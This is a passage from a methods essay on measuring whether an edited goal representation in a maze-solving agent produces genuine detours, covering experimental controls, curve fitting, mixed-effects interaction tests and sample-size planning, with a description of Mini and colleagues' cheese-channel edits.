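The same agent has a half-success depth of about 3 with a limit of 100 moves and between 4 and 5 with a limit of 1,000. Each fourfold increase in the limit moves the curve about one square deeper. A planner with a limited horizon might produce the same smooth downward slope, so the curve's shape alone is not evidence of planning. The pockets in the main family of layouts are harder than these corridors because the agent must also step sideways to clear the walls. For this agent, a pocket with k = 2 is at least as hard as a corridor of depth 4.

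The result is very sensitive to the noise. If the chance of an away step falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the average for a depth of 3 rises from 135 moves to 8,040. An experimenter should therefore measure how often the edited agent steps away from the target on open floor and give the greedy agent the same rate. Otherwise the edited agent may beat the greedy one just because it is more erratic.

### Step limits and scores

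Many maze tests set the move limit as a multiple of the shortest path. At 1.5 times, a 12-move route allows 18 moves. Each wrong step adds two moves, so the agent can make three. This limit grows in proportion to the route, while the noisy greedy agent's time quadruples with each extra square of depth, so the greedy agent starts running out of moves at very shallow depths.

But a tight limit also fails agents that are slow but reliable. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own movement to cross unfamiliar virtual houses. The agents reached their destination on 95.1% of trips when allowed up to 2,000 steps. They averaged only 62.9% on a score that counts each success as the shortest path length divided by the distance travelled, and each failure as zero. The typical successful trip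 was therefore about one and a half times as long as the shortest path, so a limit of 1.5 times that path would have failed many of them.

The experimenter can run every agent to a generous move limit and record the move on which it reaches the target. They can then calculate the success rate at any shorter limit without running the agents again, and apply the same limit to all agents when fitting curves.

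Stopping a run early because the agent seems stuck is riskier. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three models solved 6 of 150 maze episodes, and a stall rule ended 139 of the 150 when the agent had stopped making measurable changes. That rule is reasonable if anything new on the map counts as a change. A rule that required progress toward the target would end correct detours, because in a pocket with k = 8 an agent on the best route needs 21 moves to get closer to the target than it was at the start.

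Because there were so few successes, the same study relied mostly on a progress score based on how many executable actions still separated the agent from the goal. The median closest approach was 47.5 actions. A detour test also needs to measure distance in moves the agent can actually make. In the k = 8 pocket, an agent stuck at the closed end is 4 squares from the target on the grid, and one that has backed out to the mouth is 12 squares away. In actual moves, they are 24 and 16 away, so retreating counts as progress only when distance is measured in moves.

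Another shortcut is to score the move probabilities without running the agent. Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest route to a square, which keeps long routes from scoring low just for being long. For a detour, this average can hide the one move that matters. If an agent gives nine moves of a ten-move route a probability of 0.99 and the first step away from the target a probability of 0.01, the score is 0.63, but the agent has only a 0.9% chance of walking the route.

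Arrival also needs a definition, because an edited target is usually an unmarked square that a wandering agent may cross by accident. A second, stricter score could require the agent to still be within a square or two of the target ten moves later. That may be unfair to an agent whose training runs always ended on contact with the target, so the trained reference agents should be held to the same requirement.

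### How an unedited language model declines

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closest to measuring the control side of a detour test. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It received the whole map as text, with a letter or symbol for each square, and chose one move at a time. The team hid none of the map because, when part of it was hidden, this model and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and walked into dead ends they had already seen.

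The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and one of six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, the team generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each, with each run limited to 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. It fell from 100% on open floors to 84.4% at the second-highest density and 66.6% in the loop-free mazes. The share also fell with distance from the goal, but once the team allowed for size and density, distance had much effect only on the larger grids.

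A modest loss of accuracy can cause a steep loss of success. On a grid without diagonal moves, each correct step brings the agent one move closer to the target by the true route, and each wrong step takes it one move farther away. An agent that arrives in exactly 1.5 times the shortest path has therefore taken one wrong step in six. If its errors are steps and not bumps into walls, it needs about 83% accuracy to finish in time. An unedited agent whose accuracy slipped from 87% to 80% as layouts got harder could go from usually arriving to usually failing, without its pursuit of the target breaking down at any particular depth. If an edited agent produced the same curve, it would be easy to blame the edit by mistake.

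The model may also have represented the map incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of that agreement must be chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good. But walls were among the features the activations encoded least precisely, and an agent that has misplaced a wall can fail a detour even while pursuing its target.

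The performance of other unedited systems declines for different reasons. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) tested video-generating models by asking them to show an elf walking to a gift past frozen lakes. On grids of 6 by 6 squares and larger, success correlated strongly with path length (−0.60 to −0.81) and hardly at all with the number of lakes (−0.05 to 0.05). Success dropped sharply when paths reached about 12 steps. For the language model, obstacle density mattered even after controlling for distance. A reference curve from one kind of network is therefore a poor guide to another. Neither study measured how far its routes led away from the goal, so neither shows how much of the decline was due to moving away from it.

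### Wall-following

An agent that always follows the wall on one side will eventually pass through every corridor of a maze without loops, so it will reach any target without knowing where the target is. An experimenter could mistake its moves away from the target for a planned detour. The mazes that Mini and colleagues used have no loops, so this strategy would work in them. Trained agents do learn to follow walls, and the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues spent most of each episode near one.

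Path length helps to distinguish a simple wall-following program from a trained agent. Wijmans and colleagues compared their trained agents with a "Bug" program, which heads for the goal, follows any wall it hits and heads for the goal again on the far side. They even told it which way to turn at each wall. It always reached the goal, but its path score was only 46%, compared with 62.9% for the trained agents.

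The pocket layouts expose a pure wall-follower more directly, because it never reaches the target. It leaves the pocket and circles the outside repeatedly, passing two squares from the target each time. A Bug program reaches the target by a shortest route, because it starts at the closed end and the wall leads it straight out. Starting the agent two squares back from the closed end distinguishes the Bug program from a planner. With k = 4, the planner takes 14 moves from there, while the Bug program takes 18 because it first walks up to the end wall. Running each map twice with the target in different places also helps identify a pure wall-follower, which takes the same route both times.

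### Unfamiliar maps

Adding loops to a maze also defeats wall-following, but it may make other agents fail too. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two networks that take a picture of a maze and return a picture of the solution. Both were trained on 9 by 9 mazes that had no loops and always started in a dead end, and both solved such mazes perfectly. When the start had more than one open neighbour, one network's accuracy fell to 72% and the other's to 94%. Adding loops reduced accuracy sharply, and giving the first network more computing time did not help. Retraining with even a small fraction of looped mazes largely fixed the problem, so the weakness came from the training mazes.

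This affects even the easiest control in the detour test. An agent at the closed end of a pocket has one open neighbour, and removing the end wall to create the version without a detour gives it two. An agent trained only on dead-end starts might therefore do worse without the detour than with it. If the unedited agent fails to reach its original target in the same layouts, the experimenter can't attribute the edited agent's failures there to the edit.

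### Competing old goals

Mini and colleagues trained their agent with the cheese always near the top right corner, and it often still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Such an agent may back out of a pocket because the way out leads toward the corner. Once it is clear of the walls, the edit can draw it to the new target, so the whole trip looks like a planned detour.

Rotating and reflecting the maps, as in the layout procedure, exposes this only if the experimenter reports each orientation separately. Half of the eight versions of a pocket open upward or to the right. An agent that solved all of those and none of the others would score 50%, the same as an agent at its half-success depth.

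The unedited agent should also run on the same maps with no object present, since some squares are easy to reach without any edit. Mini and colleagues ran this control. Their edits worked less well on squares farther from the route to the top right corner, but the unedited agent was also less likely to go to those squares. They divided one probability by the other and found that the edits helped at every distance.

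Rotating the map, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested. But when they added a useless key to the map, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key, even though it had not been given keys as a goal in this task. Detour maps should therefore contain nothing that might have mattered in training, apart from the target object where a comparison requires it.

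### Damage from the edit

Experimenters usually reapply an edit at every step. If the edit also blurs the agent's record of the walls, the agent will fail more often on long routes, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the agent can't retreat. The harm may build up over steps if the agent has memory, but even without memory, a longer route offers more chances to go wrong. Keeping the path length constant across depths partly solves this problem.

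A sham edit deals with more of it. The experimenter makes the usual edit but points it to where the target already is, so nothing should change. Mini and colleagues did something similar in 200 mazes, replacing the activations that track the cheese with those from another maze where the cheese was on the same square. This changed the agent's most likely move at the junction between the routes to the cheese and to the corner in 11% of mazes, compared with 40% when the cheese in the other maze was on a different square. If a sham edit altered 11% of decisions at each of four junctions, it would disrupt 37% of routes.

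Arghal and colleagues ran a similar check and found no damage. They copied activations from one grid to another where the same move was correct, and the model's move stayed the same in all 144 cases. But each case was a single move on a small grid, which is much less demanding than a full detour.

General checks of competence can miss important damage. Raj chose edits that lowered a language model's score by no more than about three percentage points on any of three broad tests of knowledge and common sense. The same edits lowered its score on grade-school mathematics problems by 10.24 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. For a maze agent, a check on short, open routes would be too weak, so the agent with the sham edit should run the deepest layouts in the test.

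### The objection that goals can't be measured

All of this assumes that "heading for the target" describes something about the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. One of their main examples is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard test such definitions on a mouse that may or may not want cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as searching. If there is cheese, the mouse might want this piece, any piece, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. Its behaviour fits all of these goals, and adding detail to the description produces endless more.

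An edited target is often a bare square, which sounds like the missing cheese, but the experimenter names the square in advance and counts arrivals. Wandering therefore scores worse than searching, and the random walk above shows how much worse at each depth. A more serious problem is deciding how specifically to describe the agent's goal. An agent that reaches the named square might be heading for that square, for the general area, or for somewhere up and to the right. Moving the target a few squares and running the maps again rules out some of these descriptions, but never all of them.

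Rajcic and Søgaard also object that an agent's behaviour depends both on whether it has a goal and on whether it can reach it. A method by Everitt and colleagues first estimates what an agent can do, then measures how much of that ability it uses. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this could in theory reduce the problem. The unedited agent and the trained reference agents serve the same purpose here.

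Their case against looking for goals inside networks rests partly on an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against edits, because two networks can do the same job with very different weights, and an edit has to work in only one of them. Whether it works has to be judged from that network's behaviour.

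They conclude that a measurement shows how well a system fits the framework used to observe it, and they accept that such measurements can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend watching agents in simulation to see, for instance, how the agents persist under changing constraints. A graded detour is a small simulation of this kind, though they have in mind richer settings where many agents interact.

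The results of a comparative test can be stated without assuming that the agent wants anything. For example, a report might say that, on these maps and with a limit of 200 moves, the edited agent's half-success depth is 4 away steps and the trained reference agents' is 9, while agents given random edits with an equal effect on the network never get past 2. Readers can check this equally well whether they think goals are a convenient fiction or are stored in the network. The figures depend on the maps, the move limit and the definition of arrival, so the report has to include all three.

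## Fitting and comparing the success curves

An experimenter has to fit a curve to the share of layouts solved at each depth to find, for example, that an edited agent's half-success depth is 4 away steps and its trained reference agents' is 9. The answer depends on the choice of curve and on how the experimenter compares two curves.

### The logistic curve

Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe log-logistic curves as by far the most widely used in dose-response work. The version with four parameters suits a detour test:

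P(*x*) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (*x*/*h*)ᵇ)

*x* is the detour depth in away steps, and P is the chance of solving a layout of that depth. U is the upper limit, the success rate when no retreat is needed. L is the lower limit, the rate that success approaches as the detour gets deeper. The half-success depth, *h*, is where success is halfway between the limits, because the denominator is 2 when *x* = *h*. The exponent *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. With U = 0.9, L = 0.1, *h* = 6 and *b* = 4, success is 0.90 at depth 0, 0.85 at 3, 0.50 at 6 and 0.15 at 12.

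Psychologists use a similar curve, the psychometric function, to relate a person's accuracy to the strength of a sight or sound. The lower limit is the rate of correct guesses, and the gap between the upper limit, U, and 1 is the lapse rate, the share of trials that people get wrong however strong the stimulus is. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, show that a single lapse can badly distort the fit if the analyst assumes that U is 1. In their example, an observer has been right on all 49 trials at the strongest stimulus, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. That trial cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if U is fixed at 1, but the slope is 1.062 if U is free to vary.

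In their simulations, fixing U, the curve's upper limit, at 1 made the estimated slope up to 30% too shallow, and running more trials did not reduce the error. They recommend estimating the lapse rate, 1 − U, but capping it at 6%. That cap would be too low here, because an edited agent might fail 30% of layouts that have no detour.

Estimating U requires many runs in which success is near its upper limit. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these curves, warns that researchers very often fit the lapse rate as a free parameter without having collected such data. In a detour test, those runs come from the copies with the end wall removed and belong in the fit at *x* = 0.

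Because the half-success depth is relative to each agent's own limits, two agents can have the same one but quite different success rates. If U is 0.7 in the example above and nothing else changes, *h* is still 6, but success drops below 50% at a depth of 5. An agent whose success starts at 0.45 has a half-success depth but never reaches 50%. Ritz and colleagues consider the absolute depth, where success crosses 50%, usually more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes. Both are useful in a detour test, because a general weakness of the edit lowers the absolute depth but has little effect on the relative one.

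### Constant errors and planning horizons

The logistic curve is a convenient description and assumes nothing about why the agent fails. A constant-error model does. Suppose the agent has the same chance *e* of going wrong at every tempting choice, and one such error ruins the run. On a layout with B tempting choices,

success = (1 − *e*)ᴮ

With *e* = 0.05, success is 0.60 at B = 10 and 0.36 at B = 20. Doubling the number of choices squares the success rate. An agent in a maze can often turn back, so *e* has to mean the chance of an error that the agent doesn't correct within the move limit.

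Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to data from the research organisation METR on how AI agents' success varies with the time people need for the same tasks. The constant-error curve fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two. It also predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success. For *e* = 0.05, these lengths are 4.4 and 13.5 choices.

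A third possibility is a planning horizon. If a network can trace a route only a limited number of steps ahead, it should solve nearly everything up to that depth and almost nothing beyond it. The table compares the three curves when each crosses 50% between 13 and 14 away steps. It assumes limits of 1 and 0 and plain pockets, where the number of tempting choices equals the number of away steps.

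| Away steps | Constant error, *e* = 0.05 | Logistic, *b* = 4 | Horizon of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The constant-error curve falls fastest at the start, while the others begin with a plateau, so much of the evidence for telling them apart comes from shallow layouts. Real horizons are probably less abrupt than the one in the last column. Ritz and colleagues list a "no effect concentration" model that could fit these more gradual horizons, in which the response stays flat up to a threshold and then changes.

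### Why the shape does not prove the mechanism

The noisy greedy agent is the clearest example of how a fitted curve can suggest planning in an agent that does none. In corridors two to five squares deep, its success rates within 100 moves are within about four percentage points of a logistic curve with *h* = 3 and *b* = 7, which looks like a slightly blurred planning horizon of three squares. Raising the move limit helps distinguish a greedy agent from a planner, because it increases the greedy agent's success rate but does little for a planner that cannot see the route.

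Averaging also changes the shape of the success curve. If five trained networks have sharp horizons at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 away steps, their pooled curve declines gradually, which hides the abrupt failure of each network. The experimenter should therefore plot every network separately before averaging.

Mixed layouts distort the curve in a different way. Say *e* is 0.01 on half of the layouts and 0.15 on the other half. Average success is 0.55 with 10 tempting choices and 0.43 with 20. A single constant error rate that gave 0.55 with 10 choices would give 0.55 squared, or 0.30, with 20. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable the farther it goes, although its error rate on each layout never changes. Ord noted that METR's data might contain this effect. Later, Ord and other analysts took similar curves as evidence that agents' error rates fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task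 hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves can't show this. The same logistic curve, with limits of 1 and 0 and an exponent below 1, can come from error rates that fall, stay constant or rise. An exponent above 1 does imply a rising rate, but only if difficulty is spread in the same way at every length.

Repeating runs on the same layout recovers some of the missing information. If the error rate is constant on each layout, the chance that two runs both succeed with 10 choices equals the chance that one run succeeds with 20. This holds for the mixed layouts above, where two runs both succeed with 10 choices 43% of the time, the same as for one run with 20. If errors become more frequent along the way, a single run reaches the matching success rate at fewer than 20 choices, and if they become rarer, at more than 20.

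Even this assumes that the first steps of a deep layout are no harder than the same steps in a shallow one. Zhao tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, with 100 chains of arithmetic in which each result fed into the next step. The model attempted each chain eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions, but the model got them all right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused most of the gap. The gap was about twice as large on gpt-oss-20b, with lengths of 48 and 96 steps.

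A deeper pocket likewise puts more walls on the map from the first move. The experimenter can run the same check by using the step records to count how often the agent gets four squares back from the closed end when k = 4 and when k = 8. If it does this less often in the deeper pocket, the extra walls are hurting it before the extra retreat begins.

Failure curves are easy to overinterpret. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten language models on tasks of increasing length, reports that average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the fall was faster than a constant error rate predicts, which the paper attributes to errors that lead to more errors. But under the constant-error formula a single error already fails the task, so further errors can't lower success. If the same number of errors were bunched together, more runs would be free of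 them and success would rise.

### Four outcomes

If the edited agent does worse than the reference agents even at zero depth, and the two curves then fall in parallel or converge, the edit is weak or has damaged the network, and the agent may have no particular trouble with retreats. The sham edit helps to distinguish a weak edit from damage. If the half-success depths are also about equal, most of the loss is unrelated to detours.

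The test was built to detect an edited agent whose success curve starts level with the reference agents' curves but falls earlier. The edit is strong enough to bring this agent to the target when the way is open, but something about the detour makes it fail. The staircase layouts are used to test whether the cause is the height of the retreat or its length.

If the curves match at every depth, the edited target seems to work as well as a trained one, at least on these layouts. The match is weak evidence unless the test includes depths at which the greedy agent fails and the reference agents still succeed. A non-significant difference is not enough to establish a match, since almost any two agents will show no significant difference in a small experiment. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, say 10 percentage points, and claim a match only if the whole confidence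 interval for the gap lies within that limit in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such bounds, fixed in advance, to test whether a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

When both curves collapse at the same depth, the layouts are probably too hard for the network or require more moves than the limit allows. More runs beyond that depth won't help, but testing additional shallow depths, raising the limit, or training better reference agents can.

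### Probability and log-odds

Suppose the reference agents' success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.85 between two depths, and the edited agent's falls from 0.75 to 0.55. In probability, the edited agent has lost twice as much, 20 points against 10. But statisticians usually analyse success rates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale the reference agents have lost more, falling by 1.21 (from 2.94 to 1.73) while the edited agent falls by 0.90 (from 1.10 to 0.20).

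The comparison reverses again under the constant-error model. If the deeper layouts have ten additional tempting choices, the reference agents went wrong at about 1.1% of these and the edited agent at about 3.1%.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychology. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, here that depth harms one agent more than the other. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 saves about 14. An interaction can disappear under such a change of scale, here from time to speed, unless the lines cross. Wagenmakers and colleagues also point out that if everyone's memory eventually falls to zero, a large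 early difference between two groups has to shrink, whatever their rates of forgetting. Two success curves that both end near zero converge for the same reason.

The second of the four outcomes is fairly safe, because two agents with exactly equal success at zero depth are equal on every scale. Near 100%, though, success rates that look equal on a graph can be far apart in log-odds. Rates of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 2.3, almost twice the reference agents' whole fall in the example. It helps if the layouts without a detour are hard enough in other ways that the reference agents fail some of them. Comparing depths also avoids much of the problem, because the depth at which an agent's success drops to 50% is the same whichever scale is used for success.

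A report should give the number of layouts, runs and successes at each depth for every trained network, so that readers can fit other curves. It should give U, L, *h* and *b* with 95% confidence intervals, along with the depth at which success drops to 50%, if it does. It should also give the fall in success from zero depth to a depth chosen in advance, in both probability and log-odds, and note if the larger loss belongs to a different agent on each scale. The ratio of half-success depths is an easy headline comparison to read. If that depth is 9 for the reference agents and 4 for the others, the ratio is 2.25, meaning that the reference agents cope with detours more than twice as deep.

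### Testing the interaction

One way to test whether two half-success depths differ is to fit the curves twice, once with a shared *h* and once with separate ones, and see whether the separate fit is better by more than chance would explain. *A human-relevant alternative infection model for mucormycosis using the silkworm Bombyx mori* describes such a test on the doses that killed half of the silkworms in different groups. The standard version treats every outcome as independent. In a detour test, runs share layouts and trained networks, and a mixed logistic regression can take account of both:

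log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁E + β₂*x* + β₃E*x* + layout + seed

E is 1 for an edited agent and 0 for a reference agent, and *x* is again the depth. β₁ is the difference that editing makes to the log-odds of success at zero depth, β₂ is the change in a reference agent's log-odds with each away step, and β₃ is the extra change per step for an edited agent. The null hypothesis of the interaction test is that β₃ is zero. With β₀ = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = β₃ = −0.25, both agents succeed 95% of the time at zero depth. At ten away steps, the reference agent succeeds 62% of the time and the edited agent 12%.

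The last two terms are random effects. Some layouts are harder than others of the same depth, and networks trained with identical settings differ depending on the random seed. The model treats the layouts and networks in the experiment as samples from larger populations because the conclusions should apply beyond those 80 mazes. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that, in experiments on human reasoning, a single model can treat both the people and the test items as random effects.

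These differences can be large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a mixed logistic regression to compare AI and human reviews of scientific papers, and found that about a quarter of the variance in log-odds lay between papers. If layouts varied as much, an agent that solves a typical layout 80% of the time would solve one that is a standard deviation harder only 58% of the time. Each network should also have its own slope for depth. Otherwise, a single edited network that happens to handle depth badly can be mistaken for an effect of editing.

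The regression assumes that success has an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit of 0, which can distort the comparison between agents. Suppose both agents' success rates halve between two depths, from 0.95 to 0.475 for the reference agent and from 0.70 to 0.35 for the edited agent. The log-odds fall by 3.04 for the reference agent and 1.47 for the edited one, so depth would appear to harm the edited agent less, even though the agents differ only in their upper limits. If the two agents differ at zero depth, the experimenter needs a model that also estimates the limits.

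### How many layouts

How many layouts does it take to tell a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.6? The usual target is 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the difference is real. For two separate groups of *n* layouts, with p̄ the average of the two rates,

*n* = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two terms in the brackets come to 1.27 and 0.53. The square of their sum is 3.24, and dividing by 0.04 gives about 81 independent layouts per group. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.7 takes about 293 per group.

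That is for a single depth. The interaction compares two falls in success from zero depth, so it is also affected by noise in the zero-depth measurements. If both agents start at 0.9, detecting the difference between a fall to 0.8 and a fall to 0.6 takes about 114 layouts for each agent at each depth. Fitting a whole curve needs a similar amount of data. Wichmann and Hill found that 120 trials over six levels were too few for reliable estimates with some choices of levels, while 480 trials gave essentially unbiased estimates if U was free to vary.

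Running both agents on the same layouts reduces the number of layouts needed, because differences in layout difficulty then partly cancel out. If the agents' successes correlate at 0.3 across layouts, about 56 shared layouts are enough to distinguish success rates of 0.8 and 0.6. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a simulation for planning experiments with correlated results.

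Running an agent 81 times on one layout is no substitute for testing it on many layouts. An agent that always makes its most probable move will walk the same path every time, so the 81 runs amount to one observation. Even if the moves are random, the runs share the same walls and dead ends. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeated answers help if the chance of success on a test question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. On that assumption, ten runs on each of eight layouts give the same precision as one run on each of 20 independent layouts.

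The eight rotations and reflections of a map are also closely related, so the analysis should treat them as one layout. All the plain pockets with k = 4 then count as a single layout. Reaching 81 layouts requires varying the turns, dead ends and surrounding walls while keeping the depth the same. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

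If the agent has no memory, the experimenter can replace repeated runs with a short computation that uses the agent's move probabilities at each square of a map to find its exact chance of reaching the target within the move limit. This removes the luck of individual runs and leaves only the differences between layouts. Making the agent always take its most probable move would also remove the luck, but a memoryless agent would then repeat the same loop forever once it returned to a square it had already visited.

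Testing on more layouts does not reduce the variation between trained networks. Suppose success at some depth varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the experiment has five edited and five reference networks. The difference between the groups has a standard error of at least 6.3 points, however many mazes are used. The experimenter would have to train more networks to detect a gap of 10 points reliably.

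## Editing where a maze agent takes the target to be

The study of edited targets began with the maze agent that several of the controls above come from. In 2023, Mini and colleagues changed one number inside the agent's trained network, and the agent often walked to an empty part of the maze. This was a location edit, a change to the network's internal record of where the target is. They scored such edits across 100 mazes and plotted how the effect weakened with distance. The plot resembles a success curve from a detour test, but its horizontal axis doesn't measure how far the agent moves away from a target to reach it.

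### The agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mouse because they wanted examples of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong thing. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which in the first version was always in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. In the series of agents described earlier, which differed in the size of the cheese region in that corner, those with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

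Mini and colleagues mostly studied the agent whose region was 5 by 5 squares. It sees the whole maze as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture. The picture passes through 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. The network then outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The mouse always starts in the bottom left corner, and the mazes are between 3 and 25 squares on a side. By the end of training, this kind of agent reached the cheese in practically every maze. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent still reaches it more often than not. Otherwise it goes to the top right corner or, occasionally, settles somewhere else.

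### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, and each grid is a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers around the cheese and negative numbers elsewhere. When they moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They looked through all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that behaved this way.

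The simplest edit set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The researchers had tuned the strength by hand on a single maze. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze matching the edited activation, but it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores cheese. The edit cannot target an exact square, because each activation covers about one and a half squares of the 25 by 25 grid in each direction. A detour test on this agent should therefore count a miss of one square as an arrival.

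A second edit set the matching activation to +1.0 in all eleven channels and worked slightly better. Mini and colleagues also found that a stronger edit to one channel could not make up for leaving out the others. The network seems to keep several partly separate records of where the cheese is.

In the swapping experiment described earlier, the swap changed 40% of decisions when the cheese was on a different square and 11% when it was on the same square, which supports the claim that these channels mainly carry the cheese's location. The result was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The swap changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was on the same square. Swapping eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The average may understate the effect, since many squares offer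 no real choice and a few forks decide where the mouse ends up. The swap also worked poorly for some locations. When the activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway.

For a detour test, it matters whether the edit comes before or after any calculation of a route. Mini and colleagues point out that convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring positions. At the edited layer, cheese in the top left corner of the picture can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and cheese in the middle can affect 100. So if the mouse and the cheese are more than about 16 squares apart, no activation at this layer can depend on both. Any calculation of a route between them would have to happen later, where it could still use the edited location, but nobody has shown that the network calculates one.

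### Two vectors that work in one direction

Mini and colleagues also edited whole layers at once. To make a "cheese vector", they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, both times with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. They subtracted this vector from the activations at every step of a run. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn toward the cheese at the fork. Adding the vector had no effect.

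The "top-right vector" came from a pair of mazes that differed in how far up the mouse could get on the right side. Adding it drew the mouse toward the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

Subtracting the cheese vector may hide the cheese from the network. If the network already registers the cheese fully, adding the vector would change nothing. Mini and colleagues found some support for this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was in about the same place. Subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture in some mazes, but not in others. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the vector's effect did not come just from disturbing the network.

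The top-right vector may work similarly, by making the network respond as if there were an open path to the corner. If so, subtracting the vector would do nothing when the network has not registered such a path. Neither vector can send the mouse to a place the experimenter chooses, so neither is suitable as the main edit in a detour test. The cheese vector could still be useful for removing a competing target when real cheese has to stay in the maze.

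### Scoring the direct route

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues used the score described earlier, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves on the shortest route to a square. If the route has *t* moves with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ, this normalized path probability is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/*t*)

On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all open squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese to the square gave higher scores than either edit. The team removed the cheese from the maze for the edit tests, so these figures do not measure how well an edit works when the cheese is also present.

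A score of 0.695 may sound as if the mouse gets there about 70% of the time. But on a 20-move route with that score, the chance of making all 20 moves correctly is 0.695²⁰, or about 1 in 1,450. With a score of 0.647 it is about 1 in 6,000. The small gap between the scores is thus a fourfold difference in the chance of walking straight to the target, and both chances are tiny. (The published averages mix easy squares with hard ones, so few individual routes will have exactly these scores.)

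Walking straight to the target is also a stricter standard than arriving. Suppose a mouse in a 20-move corridor steps forward with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3. It has less than a 0.1% chance of making the trip without stepping back, but it always arrives eventually, after 48 moves on average. The earlier example of a route with one very unlikely move has a similar score, 0.63 compared with the corridor's 0.70. But if the unlikely move is at a fork whose other branch leads to the top right corner, where the mouse stays, the mouse almost never arrives.

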